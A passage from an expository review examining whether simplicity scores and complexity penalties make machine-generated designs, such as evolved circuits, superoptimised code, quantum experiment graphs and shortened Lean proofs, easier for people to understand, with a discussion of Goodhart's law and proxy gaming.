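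A count of parts would give the coupled and uncoupled tasks the same score. Description length would score the coupled task higher if it included the links, since 16 links take more symbols to write than four. But the participants couldn't see how the system worked and had to find settings by trial and error. A reviewer normally has the description and may be able to calculate the effect of a change. The experiments are therefore good evidence that coupling makes a system harder to adjust, but less direct evidence that it makes a design harder to check.

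Kaushik Sinha and Olivier de Weck have proposed a score that counts parts and connections separately:

C = C₁ + C₂C₃.

C₁ adds up the complexity of the parts and C₂ that of the connections. C₃ depends on the pattern of connections. To calculate it, they make a table of which parts connect to which, add up the table's singular values (numbers that measure how much independent structure it has) and divide by the number of parts. Here is what this gives for four parts:

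| Arrangement | Connections | C₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Star: one central part joined to the other three | 3 | 0.87 |
| Chain: each part joined to the next | 3 | 1.12 |
| Every part joined to every other | 6 | 1.50 |

The star and the chain have equally many parts and connections, but the chain gets a higher score because its connections are less centralised.

Sinha and de Weck tested the score by timing people as they assembled ball-and-stick models like those used in chemistry lessons. Doubling the structural complexity score more than doubled the assembly time, and times varied more as the score rose. This supports the combined score, but the more complex models had more parts as well as more connections, so it is weaker evidence about connections alone than the coupling experiments are. Assembling a model is also a very different task from finding a fault in a machine.

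### Circuits without a plan

Hardware reverse engineering may be the nearest equivalent in engineering to reviewing an unfamiliar machine-made design. The engineer starts from a netlist, which lists a circuit's gates and the wires between them. The netlist usually lacks the original designer's names and module divisions, so the engineer has to work out which gates form an adder, a counter or a controller.

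In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020) observed eight people who had completed a 14-week training course as they worked on a realistic netlist, and compared them with one expert. They recorded what people did on screen and tested their cognitive abilities. They identified three phases in the work, found strategies that distinguished the fastest participants from the slowest, and suggested that working memory might help people solve such problems efficiently.

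If working memory limits understanding, circuits that readers can divide into blocks should be easier to follow than circuits that require tracking many signals at once. Some larger circuits would then be easier to follow than smaller ones. But the study had so few participants that the link to working memory is only a hypothesis. Becker and colleagues also did not compare a small circuit with a larger one that did the same job, which would test a complexity penalty directly.

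There is little evidence on practising engineers. The coupling and assembly experiments used simplified tasks that need no engineering knowledge, and the netlist study had one expert. None of these studies gave practising engineers two equivalent designs of different sizes and measured how many faults the engineers found in each.

### The parts that people name

To measure how long a design's description is for a person, researchers need to know which parts people recognise. Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Concept Libraries from Language about Object Structure*, collected people's written descriptions of about 2,000 objects. A computer program had drawn each object from simple shapes, so the researchers knew exactly how it was built. They could then rewrite the programs using different libraries of larger parts and see which library matched the words people used.

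Suppose a drawing contains a wheel with six spokes. With a library of only circles and lines, describing the wheel takes seven items each time it appears. Adding "wheel" to the library reduces that to one, but gives people one more concept to learn. A library with a separate name for every object would make each description one word long, but it would need 2,000 names.

People's vocabularies fell between these extremes. Wong and colleagues found that people favour words that keep descriptions short while keeping the vocabulary small, which is much the same trade-off as in minimum description length. The finding is some of the best evidence that description length can reflect how people think, provided that the researcher takes the vocabulary from people and includes its size in the total length.

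The same design can then have quite different description lengths for a generator and for a person. If a generator builds from circles and lines, a node count in its vocabulary would be the same for a wheel as for some other arrangement of seven shapes, so the generator has no basis for favoring the wheel. A person can describe the wheel in one word but may need a paragraph for the other arrangement.

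Wong and colleagues studied how people describe objects, but did not test whether objects with shorter descriptions were easier to understand or check. Their objects also resembled things with everyday names. The parts of an evolved antenna or an unfamiliar circuit may have no names, so a reviewer would have to invent some to describe the design.

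## Case reports of compact designs, opaque and clear

Engineers and scientists have also published accounts of single designs that were unusually hard or easy to understand. The readers were experts, and some spent far longer on one design than any participant in an experiment. But people usually write about a design because it is striking, and nobody has counted the unremarkable ones. We can therefore learn from these accounts that a compact design can be opaque, but not how often that happens.

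### A circuit that depended on its chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Adrian Thompson evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells an engineer can reconnect by loading new settings into its memory. The genetic algorithm could use 100 cells in one corner of the chip, configured by 1,800 bits. It tested every candidate on the real chip, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

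The circuit had no clock or outside components for measuring time. Each cell responded in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasted about 20,000 times as long. The final circuit did the task without visible error, which many people had thought impossible under these conditions.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many as he could constant without changing the circuit's behaviour. That left 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when their outputs were held constant. In the most extreme case, the cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

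Thompson and Paul Layzell published a fuller analysis in 1999. They redrew the 32 cells as a diagram of logic gates, measured internal signals and power use, simulated the circuit, and rebuilt it from separate chips. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version could distinguish the tones. They also found that the circuit measures the length of each pulse in the incoming tone and sets its output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. But they could detect no activity anywhere in the circuit during the pulse itself, which lasts 50 or 500 microseconds, so the circuit was timing the pulse by some means other than signals passing between gates.

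Thompson and Layzell found their best clue in an earlier circuit, the first candidate in the evolutionary run that had responded to frequency at all. Its output oscillated at one of two speeds after each pulse, depending on the pulse's length. One part of the final circuit did much the same, and the other two parts turned the oscillation into a steady output. This also explained the unconnected cells, which lay next to the paths of signals whose exact delays were crucial. Thompson and Layzell didn't find out what set the speed, but they guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

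The 1,800 bits leave out physical details that the circuit uses, so even a more skilled reader could not have understood the circuit from the design alone. The same bits worked less well on a second chip of the same type. The best circuit's score fell by about 7% even when it was moved to a different corner of the original chip.

An evolved circuit might work for weeks and then fail because of its own internal dynamics, which a short test would never reveal. Thompson and Layzell showed that such a failure was very unlikely in this circuit, because every pulse resets all the gates to the same state. A reviewer can therefore sometimes rule out an important fault without knowing how the whole design works.

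According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell and Jon Bird also evolved a set of oscillators and reported in 2002 that it was difficult to say exactly how the circuits worked.

Thompson's search had no complexity penalty and scored candidates only on the difference between their outputs for the two tones. Thompson thought the small number of working cells might be a side effect of selection for circuits that mutations rarely damage. So the case shows that a small circuit can be very hard to understand, but it doesn't show the effect of rewarding smallness.

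### A bent wire in orbit

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, with an antenna that a genetic algorithm had designed. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The antenna is a single unbranched wire with several bends. It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

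The program described each antenna as a list of instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "rotate by this angle". It scored each antenna on how well it matched the radio equipment and how strongly and evenly it transmitted in the required directions. Like Thompson's search, the program did not penalize size. The antenna is simple mainly because the engineers ruled out branches, which they had found hard to build precisely.

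A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission. Each satellite carries two antennas, and in tests on a model of the satellite, two conventional antennas were 38% efficient, one conventional and one evolved antenna were 80% efficient, and two evolved antennas were 93% efficient. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one.

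Linden and colleagues say that expert designers would probably not have come up with the antenna's odd, organic-looking shape. But they don't report that anyone tried to explain the shape and failed. They simulated the antenna and measured it in a test chamber, which was enough to approve it for flight. The physics is standard, since a simulator can calculate the field of any bent wire. The antenna is therefore much weaker evidence of opacity than Thompson's circuit.

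An earlier version of the antenna had four identical arms, each at right angles to the next, and met the original requirements. Then NASA moved the satellites to a lower orbit, where the antenna also had to transmit straight up. The engineers could see from the symmetry that no antenna with four identical arms would do this, because the signals from the arms cancel in that direction. They evolved the single-arm replacement in less than a month. The four-arm antenna had more parts, but its symmetry let experts find a serious fault by reasoning alone. Linden and colleagues mention no comparable shortcut for the bent wire.

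### Four instructions for the sign of a number

*Superoptimizer*, a 1987 paper by Massalin, describes a program that finds the shortest machine code for a given function. It tries every one-instruction program, then every two-instruction program, and so on until one gives the right answers. It is the purest complexity penalty among these cases because it minimises only length.

One of its results is a program for the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. On a Motorola processor, a compiler produced nine instructions for this and Massalin thought a clever programmer could manage six, while the superoptimiser's program had four.

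The program uses two storage locations, d0 and d1, and a single bit called the carry. Addition sets the carry to 1 when the result has one digit too many to fit, and subtraction sets it to 1 when it has to borrow. The input starts in d0 and the answer ends up in d1, whose starting value doesn't matter:

| Instruction | What it does | Input 5 | Input −5 | Input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add d0,d0` | doubles d0 | d0 = 10, carry = 0 | d0 = −10, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 |
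| `subx d1,d1` | subtracts d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 | d1 = −1, carry = 1 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 |
| `negx d0` | subtracts d0 and the carry from zero | d0 = −10, carry = 1 | d0 = 9, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 |
| `addx d1,d1` | doubles d1 and adds the carry | d1 = 1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 |

Doubling −5 sets the carry because the processor stores negative numbers with a leading 1, and doubling pushes that 1 out. After the second instruction, d1 is −1 for negative inputs and 0 for all others. The third instruction matters only for its effect on the carry, because the program never uses the value it leaves in d0.

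Massalin calls the logic "really convoluted", but anyone who knows the instructions can trace it in a few minutes. The hard part is that the instructions pass information through the carry, which doesn't appear in their text. Massalin checked the superoptimiser's programs by hand and had yet to find a wrong one. Massalin found the checking "not difficult" because the programs had only about 4 to 13 instructions.

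A reader can still misunderstand this program after reading an explanation of it. Massalin writes that the third instruction sets the carry if and only if d0 was nonzero. But doubling the most negative number the processor can store, −2,147,483,648, leaves zero in d0. The program still correctly gives −1, because the carry left over from the second instruction forces a borrow. The test inputs that Massalin lists for this function run from −1,024 to 1,024, so they don't include this case. A reader who relied on the explanation and those tests would not have known why the code handles it correctly.

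Massalin also noticed that the same short sequences kept recurring. The first two steps of the sign program, which extract a number's sign, appear again in a program for absolute value. Three other instructions, which select one of two numbers depending on a third, appear in programs for both the maximum and the minimum. A reader who learns these sequences can read the next program in larger pieces, much as a chess master reads a position.

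Another program converts two-digit numbers from a format that stores each decimal digit separately in four bits. In this format, 42 is stored as 0100 0010, which is 66 in ordinary binary. The six-instruction program takes the part that holds the tens digit (64), divides it by 8, multiplies by 3 and subtracts the result from 66, which gives 42. These steps look arbitrary until someone writes them as algebra. If the digits are H and L, the stored number is 16H + L, and the program subtracts 6H to leave 10H + L. Massalin later recognised the same trick in a longer program for eight-digit numbers, which uses it to convert four pairs of digits at once.

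### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Volker Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, published in 1969, came from a person, but it raises the same problem as a machine-made design. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, one with rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the other with rows (e, f) and (g, h), the usual method calculates

ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh,

which takes eight multiplications. Strassen's method takes seven:

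- P₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- P₂ = (c + d)e
- P₃ = a(f − h)
- P₄ = d(g − e)
- P₅ = (a + b)h
- P₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- P₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The four answers, in the same order, are P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇, P₃ + P₅, P₂ + P₄ and P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆. For example, P₃ + P₅ is af − ah + ah + bh, and the two middle terms cancel to leave af + bh. The saving grows for larger matrices, because a program can divide a large matrix into four blocks and apply the method again inside each block. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, repeating this until the blocks are single numbers reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

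Strassen's method is compact only if one counts just the multiplications. According to *On symmetries of the Strassen algorithm* (Burichenko, 2014), it uses 7 multiplications and 18 additions, while the usual method uses 8 multiplications and 4 additions. A complexity score based on node count would therefore be higher for Strassen's method than for the usual one.

Checking Strassen's algorithm takes a few minutes of school algebra. But Grochow and Moore (2017), in *Designing Strassen's Algorithm*, say that the check doesn't explain why such a method exists. According to *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016), Strassen himself had set out to prove that seven multiplications were not enough to multiply two 2×2 matrices.

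Mathematicians spent decades looking for a better explanation. Grochow and Moore cite eight earlier attempts, starting in 1971, and think each relies on ad hoc steps or calculations that give little insight. In 1988 Michael Clausen found a derivation based on symmetry, but it depended on what Grochow and Moore call a "seemingly magical" property of one multiplication table.

Grochow and Moore's own derivation starts with an equilateral triangle and an arrow from its centre to each corner. The three arrows add up to zero and are spread evenly enough that matrix multiplication can be written as a sum over every ordered choice of three corners, with repeats allowed. Grochow and Moore then replace some of the arrows in this sum with differences between arrows. If a choice repeats a corner, one of the differences is zero and the term disappears. Only the six orderings of three different corners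 remain, and each takes one multiplication.

They then expand the differences to check what the replacement has changed. This gives eight groups of terms, six of which vanish because the arrows add up to zero. One of the remaining two is matrix multiplication itself, and the other is an unwanted extra that one more multiplication removes. Together with the six multiplications in the replacement, that makes seven.

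This version uses different numbers from Strassen's, but the triangle explains his method too, because Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that any two methods with seven multiplications are the same up to a change of coordinates. *Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm* (2017) also relies on this result.

The derivation is longer than Strassen's list and needs some university mathematics, but it gives the reader an idea to reuse. Replacing the triangle with a tetrahedron, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, gives a method for multiplying n × n matrices with n³ − n + 1 multiplications. For 3 × 3 matrices that is 25 instead of 27, although other methods need fewer. The short list makes it obvious that Strassen's method uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it works in any number system that has them. The derivation hides this, since the triangle version also needs fractions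 and the square root of 3.

### Radio circuits that are small but not short

In December 2024, researchers at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a method for automatically designing parts of radio chips. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* reports that they combined deep learning with an evolutionary algorithm to design antennas, filters, power splitters and other components. The lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, told The Engineer, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

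The Princeton designs may take up little space on a chip, but their descriptions are long, so they are not evidence about whether short descriptions are hard to understand. Sengupta describes the structures, which are patterns of metal, as complex and random-looking. *Survival of the Fastest*, a 2026 Princeton thesis on the same kind of problem, uses a grid of pixels. A grid of 20 × 20 pixels, each either metal or empty, takes 400 bits to describe, and if the pattern is random, no shorter description exists. An engineer can describe a conventional coil with a few numbers, such as its width and number of turns.

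More recent work can also lead readers to confuse a small chip with a short description. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports chips that are "significantly smaller" than earlier ones, partly because the algorithm places metal in several layers instead of one. The extra layers save area, but each one adds another pattern to describe.

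Electronics For You describes a later system from Sengupta's group that produced working circuits as good as, and sometimes better than, those of experienced engineers. The article quotes a description of radio design as a "dark art" in which even small layout changes matter. If so, some human designs may also be hard to explain, and the machine's methods are not the only reason its circuits are hard to understand. None of these reports includes how long anyone spent trying to understand a particular circuit.

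### Quantum experiments pruned to a few links

Pruning made designs for experiments with entangled photons easier to understand. Mario Krenn and other physicists had used computers to design such experiments for several years. The designs were long sequences of lasers, crystals and mirrors, and scientists sometimes needed weeks or months to work out why one succeeded. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) presents a program called Theseus that describes an experiment as a graph instead.

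Each point in the graph is a path a photon can take, and each link is a source that may send a pair of photons down two paths. The link's colours show the photons' states, and its weight shows how strong the source is. The experimenter keeps only the runs in which every path delivers exactly one photon, so each possible outcome corresponds to a set of links that touches every point once.

Theseus starts with every possible link and adjusts the weights, penalising large ones, until the experiment produces the desired quantum state. When the result is at least 95% faithful to the target, the program removes one link and repeats the adjustment with the remaining weights.

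In one case, the target was a state of six photons that are all 0, all 1 or all 2. The full graph had 135 links. Krenn and colleagues report that the pruned design produces the three wanted outcomes and one unwanted mixture. Nine links are enough to produce these four outcomes. They form a triangular prism, with two triangles joined by three struts. Each wanted outcome uses one strut and the two triangle edges that the strut doesn't touch. The unwanted mixture uses all three struts.

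Once a reader sees this, the remedy is fairly obvious, which is to give the struts less weight than the other links. If the struts have a weight of ω and the other links a weight of 1, each wanted outcome has a strength of ω and the unwanted one has a strength of ω³. The fidelity is 1/(1 + ω⁴/3), which is 75% when ω is 1 and 98% when ω is 0.5. However, the experiment succeeds only about a fifth as often when ω is 0.5 as when it is 1.

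Earlier work had shown that this kind of equipment could not produce a perfect version of this state. Krenn and colleagues learned from the pruned graph how to get as close as they liked, and they could extend the method to more photons and more states without running the program again. They learned from another design how to cancel an unwanted outcome by giving it two routes with opposite signs. They also recognised one of Theseus's ideas in an experiment from 16 years earlier, and so found a new way to interpret the experiment.

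Following the philosopher Henk de Regt, Krenn and colleagues treat this ability to predict consequences without calculating them as a sign of understanding. It is a more demanding test than saying that a design looks clear. But the readers had built Theseus themselves, and some had worked with these graphs for years. A physicist who had never seen such a graph might have found the old equipment diagrams easier to read.

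Theseus both pruned its designs and switched to representing them as graphs, which made the search much faster and so made pruning practical. A comparison with the earlier designs therefore can't separate the benefit of fewer parts from the benefit of the graph representation. A graph also omits some details that a reviewer of the finished experiment would have to check, since several arrangements of equipment can implement the same graph.

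*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) extends the method to 100 experiments. This shows that the graphs can describe many kinds of experiment, but only a study of outside readers could show how many of the designs are easy to understand.

### Short programs that mathematicians could learn from

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, introduced in 2023, searches for programs that solve mathematical problems. A language model proposes changes to a function, and an automatic test scores each new version. Among earlier programs that perform alike, FunSearch is more likely to build on the shorter ones.

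Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three of the points on a line. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 such points, and the largest cap set previously known had 496. FunSearch found one with 512.

A list of the 512 points would prove the record just as well as the program, but the reader would see 4,096 digits with no explanation for any of them. The program is much shorter and describes how to build the set. Such a description was more useful in a related problem with 12 coordinates. When the researchers read that program, they noticed that it treated the coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the result unchanged.

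They then told FunSearch to consider only sets with this symmetry. That made larger problems manageable, and the results raised the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from a factor of 2.2180 per dimension to 2.2202. Because this improvement came from what they learned by reading the code, it is good evidence that they had understood something real. As with Theseus, though, the readers belonged to the team that built the system. They also reported the programs that taught them something, but not how many others they had read without learning anything.

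### Why some designs were clearer than others

A reward for small size doesn't separate the clear cases from the opaque ones. Massalin's program and Theseus both worked to make their designs small, but one produced convoluted code and the other produced graphs that physicists could generalise. Thompson's search had no such reward and produced the most opaque design of all. The table compares the cases on three other possible explanations:

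| Design | Were the parts familiar? | Did parts interact in ways the description left out? | Did one idea cover many designs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone detector | Yes, but not used as logic gates | Yes | None found |
| ST5 antenna | Yes | No | None reported |
| Sign program | Yes | No, but the carry is easy to overlook | Partly, through idioms |
| Strassen's method | Yes | No | Yes, after a new derivation |
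| Princeton radio circuits | Pixels, not standard components | No sign of it | None reported |
| Quantum graphs | Yes, to the team | No | Yes |
| FunSearch programs | Yes | No | Yes |

Familiar parts explain little about why some designs were clear and others opaque, because almost all the designs had them. Any programmer of that processor knew the four instructions in the sign program, and anyone can add and multiply. The combination was unfamiliar. Massalin's idioms suggest that readers can learn combinations if the same ones keep appearing, which would favour a generator that reuses its tricks over one that finds a new trick each time.

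Thompson's circuit differed from the other designs because it relied on interactions outside its specification. With enough patience or a simulator, people could in principle work out the other designs' behaviour from their descriptions, but Thompson and Layzell could not do so for the circuit because its description left out something it used. An engineer can guard against this by testing whether a design still works on a second chip or in an independent simulator. Hidden interactions don't explain why Strassen's method puzzled mathematicians for decades, since it had none.

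The explanation that best fits these cases is that a design is easier to understand when it contains one general idea. The physicists and the FunSearch team each found a pattern that applied beyond the design they were studying, and Strassen's method became clearer once the triangle showed why it worked for other sizes too. But this explanation is partly circular, because people are likely to say they understand a design when they have found a general idea in it. The idea may also be present for years before anyone sees it. Burichenko found that Strassen's method has at least 36 symmetries, which are not apparent from the list of seven products.

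Strassen's method is also the closest thing here to a controlled comparison, because mathematicians have both a short description and a longer explanation of essentially the same design. A reviewer can use the seven products to check in a few minutes whether the method gives the right answer, but will learn more from the triangle about why it works and whether the idea extends to larger matrices.

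## What happens when an optimiser is rewarded for simplicity

People or a program produced most of the designs in the reading experiments without much effort to shorten them. An optimiser with a complexity penalty, by contrast, may search millions of candidates for the best scores. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect that this will make the scores a worse guide to how easy a design is to understand. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse once a government uses them for control.

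### Noise and unfamiliar designs

The mildest form of the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, comes from noise in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best one, so a team that picks this way should expect some disappointment.

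Researchers often write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. Suppose M is a simplicity score, G is how clear a design is to a reader, and G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. A design that scores 4 points above average will be about 2 points clearer than average, and the other 2 points will come from ξ. A higher score therefore still means a clearer design, but by only half as much as the score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this model and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancies follow a bell curve. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the effect can be strong, and a higher score among the top scorers can even go with a worse result.

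A different problem, extremal Goodhart, occurs when the optimiser produces designs unlike those on which people checked the proxy. For example, node count may track difficulty fairly well among formulas whose constants have two or three digits. Nobody has checked it on formulas with 120-digit constants, because people don't write them, but an optimiser has no reason to avoid them if extra digits don't raise its complexity score.

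Developers can deal with noise by discounting the score, but the discount doesn't help with a new kind of design, because they estimated the noise from the old kind. *Embedded Agency* also warns that the failure may be invisible under weak optimisation, so a trial run with a mild penalty can look fine. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies outcomes by what happens to the goal among designs above a threshold score as the threshold rises. A researcher could test a complexity score in a similar way, by measuring how well readers understand the simplest 10% of a program's designs, then the simplest 1%, then 0.1%.

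Short designs by people may also be clear for a reason that an optimiser doesn't reproduce. A physicist who understands a problem well can often write a short formula with recognisable terms. That understanding makes the formula both short and clear, so a program that only shortens formulas may not make them clearer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in training language models. If informative answers tend to be long, training with a reward that favours length will produce longer answers that are no better.

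### A constant that can hold any dataset

When a design's complexity score falls, the complexity may have moved somewhere the score doesn't count. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives an extreme example. This formula can fit any list of numbers between 0 and 1, to any chosen precision, by changing one constant, α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α).

Here x is the position in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on) and τ is the number of bits of precision for each value. With different values of α, the same formula produces drawings of animals, a recording of a man saying "Hello world" and small colour pictures of ships and frogs.

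The trick is to write the data one after another into the digits of a single number, then use x to shift the right digits to the front. In decimal, for example, 0.31, 0.75 and 0.42 become 0.317542. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole-number part gives 0.7542, which begins with the second value. Doing it again gives 0.42.

In the formula, the sine does the dropping, because sin² repeats whenever its input grows by π. Each value y first has to go in as arcsin(√y)/π, so that sin² turns it back into y. For the values 0.50, 0.19 and 0.90, this gives 0.25, 0.14 and 0.40 to two digits, which join up as 0.251440. The formula

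sin²(0.25144π × 100^x)

then gives 0.50 when x is 0, 0.19 when x is 1 and 0.90 when x is 2. At x = 1, for example, the input is 25.144π. The 25 makes no difference, and sin²(0.144π) is 0.19. Boué's formula does the same thing in binary, with 2^τ in place of 100 and arcsin √α in place of 0.25144π.

In Boué's worked example, 50 random values at 8 bits each need 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits. A thousand values would need about 2,400 digits. The formula has eleven nodes and one fitted parameter in both cases.

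The formula no longer looks simple once the bits of its constant are counted. By Desmond's method, the structure takes 11 × log₂ 10, or about 37 bits, and the constant takes another 400. A plain list of the values takes 400 bits, so the formula is a longer description of the data than the list. It also can't predict anything, because it only reads out stored digits. Boué shows that it fails to continue a time series beyond the stored values.

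Ordinary software limits this trick because a standard double-precision number holds 53 significant bits, enough for only six 8-bit values. A formula with several such constants could still store a good part of a small dataset.

### Library calls, interactions and work left to the reader

Complexity can also move into the operations that a design uses. For example, proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, consist largely of commands called tactics. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that when a proof calls `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, Lean generates a certificate that the answer is correct. The person writing the proof writes one word, and the certificate goes into the full proof that Lean checks.

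*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem about a sequence in which each term is one more than the last. The first 98 terms add up to 137, and the task is to find the sum of the even-numbered terms. A person might notice that each even-numbered term is one more than the term before it. There are 49 such pairs, so the even-numbered terms add up to (137 + 49)/2 = 93.

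An AI system's original proof is dozens of lines long. It shows that term n is the starting value plus n, then works out the starting value. The shortened proof has two commands, one that expands the sums into individual terms and one that solves the resulting equations. Neither proof uses the pairing idea, but the long one includes intermediate facts that a reader can check. In the short one, those steps happen inside the commands. The short proof also takes Lean 10.8 seconds to check, compared with 0.9 for the original.

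A library call can also be a real improvement. *ProofJudge* (2026) describes a contribution to Mathlib, Lean's main library, that proved from scratch a result Mathlib already contained. The maintainers accepted a version that replaces the whole proof with one line calling the existing result. Readers who know the library can follow this version just as well, and others can look the result up.

Interactions between parts are another place for complexity to go. The usual way to swap two numbers in a program uses a third variable:

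```
t = a
a = b
b = t
```

A score that counts variables would favour this version:

```
a = a + b
b = a - b
a = a - b
```

If a is 3 and b is 5, then a becomes 8, b becomes 3 and a becomes 5. It works, but after the first line a holds neither number, and the reader has to follow all three lines together to see why the result is right. It also fails if a and b are two names for the same storage location, because the second line sets that location to zero and the number is lost. The version with a third variable handles that case correctly.

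Finally, a design can leave work to the reader. Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026), in *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, study how many intermediate results a reader has to keep in mind while following a proof. Suppose D follows from B and C, and E follows from A and D. These are two possible orders for the same five steps:

| Order | Results to remember after each step | Most at once | Total |
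|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 9 |
| B, C, D, A, E | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 7 |

Every measure of length gives both orders the same score. In one real proof that there is no largest prime number, the first step introduces an expression that the proof doesn't use until 47 steps later. Lindsay and colleagues wrote algorithms that find better orders. They call their totals proxies for mental effort, so these need checking with readers too.

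The remaining work can also require expertise. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examines ten Lean proofs that OpenAI released, which total about 21.6 million bytes. Lean checks the reasoning, so a person needs to read only 0.263% of the text to judge whether the formal statements mean what mathematicians intended. One result concerns a conjecture by Alain Connes. The 223 relevant lines of Lean are quick to read, but a specialist who also reads Lean fluently would need days to certify that they express the conjecture. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert had checked this part.

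### Optimising the wrong proxy

Developers might hope that all reasonable complexity scores pick out much the same designs. Lage and four colleagues tested this in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. They trained 500 decision trees on each of three datasets: one synthetic, one about poisonous mushrooms and one about people's incomes. They also trained 250 neural networks to predict types of forest cover. They kept only models that passed an accuracy threshold, and scored them with four proxies:

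- the number of nodes
- the number of features the model uses
- the average number of steps from the top of the tree to an answer
- the average number of different features along the way

For the neural networks, they scored small decision trees that imitate the network near a particular input.

They then simulated a developer who optimises one proxy when another is the true measure of interpretability. The best model by one proxy could rank far down the list by another. This could happen with the trees described earlier. A lopsided tree that settles most cases at the first fork has a short average path but may have many nodes further down.

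A second simulation tested how much data a developer needs from people. Because a person can work through only a few cases, the researchers calculated the right proxy on a small sample of inputs and compared this with calculating the wrong proxy accurately. They chose better models with the small sample of the right proxy on every dataset, although the neural networks needed larger samples. No people took part, and real response times are noisier than a calculated score, so a developer would need more measurements than the simulation suggests.

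The next experiment used real readers for the mushroom and income trees. Machine learning researchers worked out a tree's answer for a given case, and the tree's score was the average time they took. A statistical model used the results so far to choose which tree to test next. Over ten rounds, the times fell to about the same level as for the trees that were best by the proxies. Practice explains little of this, because someone who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

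The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for the income data. An ordinary proxy would therefore have worked well on each dataset, but a developer would have had to know which one to use. The evidence is limited to one run on each dataset with a small group of readers. It also covers only how quickly people can follow a tree, which is a poor guide to whether they would notice a fault in it. A pilot study with online workers failed because their times varied too much, and Lage's group recommends testing the people who will use the models.

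### Shortening formal proofs

Formal proofs are the clearest case of AI systems optimising directly for brevity, because Lean can confirm that a shortened proof is still correct. *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite Lean proofs to improve a chosen score. One score was the number of tactics. Another, the "Readability Metric", was the share of tactics that are `have` statements, which state an intermediate result before proving it.

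In the conference version of the paper, Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues (2025) call this ratio "declarativity" rather than "readability". The average improvement of 9.34 points is the same as the readability figure on the project's web page, *ImProver Aggregate Results*. The new name is more accurate because the evaluation involved no readers. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to a similar use of words in learning theory, where they think the name "simplicity" is used in place of a missing theorem.

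The ratio is also easy to inflate. If 2 of a proof's 10 tactics are `have` statements, the score is 20%. Adding ten irrelevant `have` statements, such as 1 = 1, raises the score to 60% and makes the proof worse. Ahuja and colleagues warn about such "degenerate solutions" and try to prevent them by showing the model good examples written by people. When ImProver minimised length, it shortened about 35% of the proofs, by an average of 55%.

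Gu and colleagues trained a model, ProofOptimizer, to shorten proofs. Its reward increases with the share of a proof it removes, and it gets no reward if Lean rejects the result. Applied repeatedly, it shortened AI-written proofs by an average of 87% on one set of competition problems and 57% on a harder set. It also cut four proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by about half. Gu and colleagues introduce the work by saying that excessive length makes such proofs difficult for people to understand. They measured the proofs' length, checking time and usefulness for training other models, but did not test whether people found the shorter proofs easier to understand.

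Most of the proofs also became faster to check, but a few became far slower. One original proof splits a problem into 71 cases and tries the tactic `omega` on each, which solves 69 of them before a slower search begins. ProofOptimizer removed `try omega`, which shortened the proof but raised its checking time from 4.9 to 74.6 seconds, because the slower search now covers all 71 cases.

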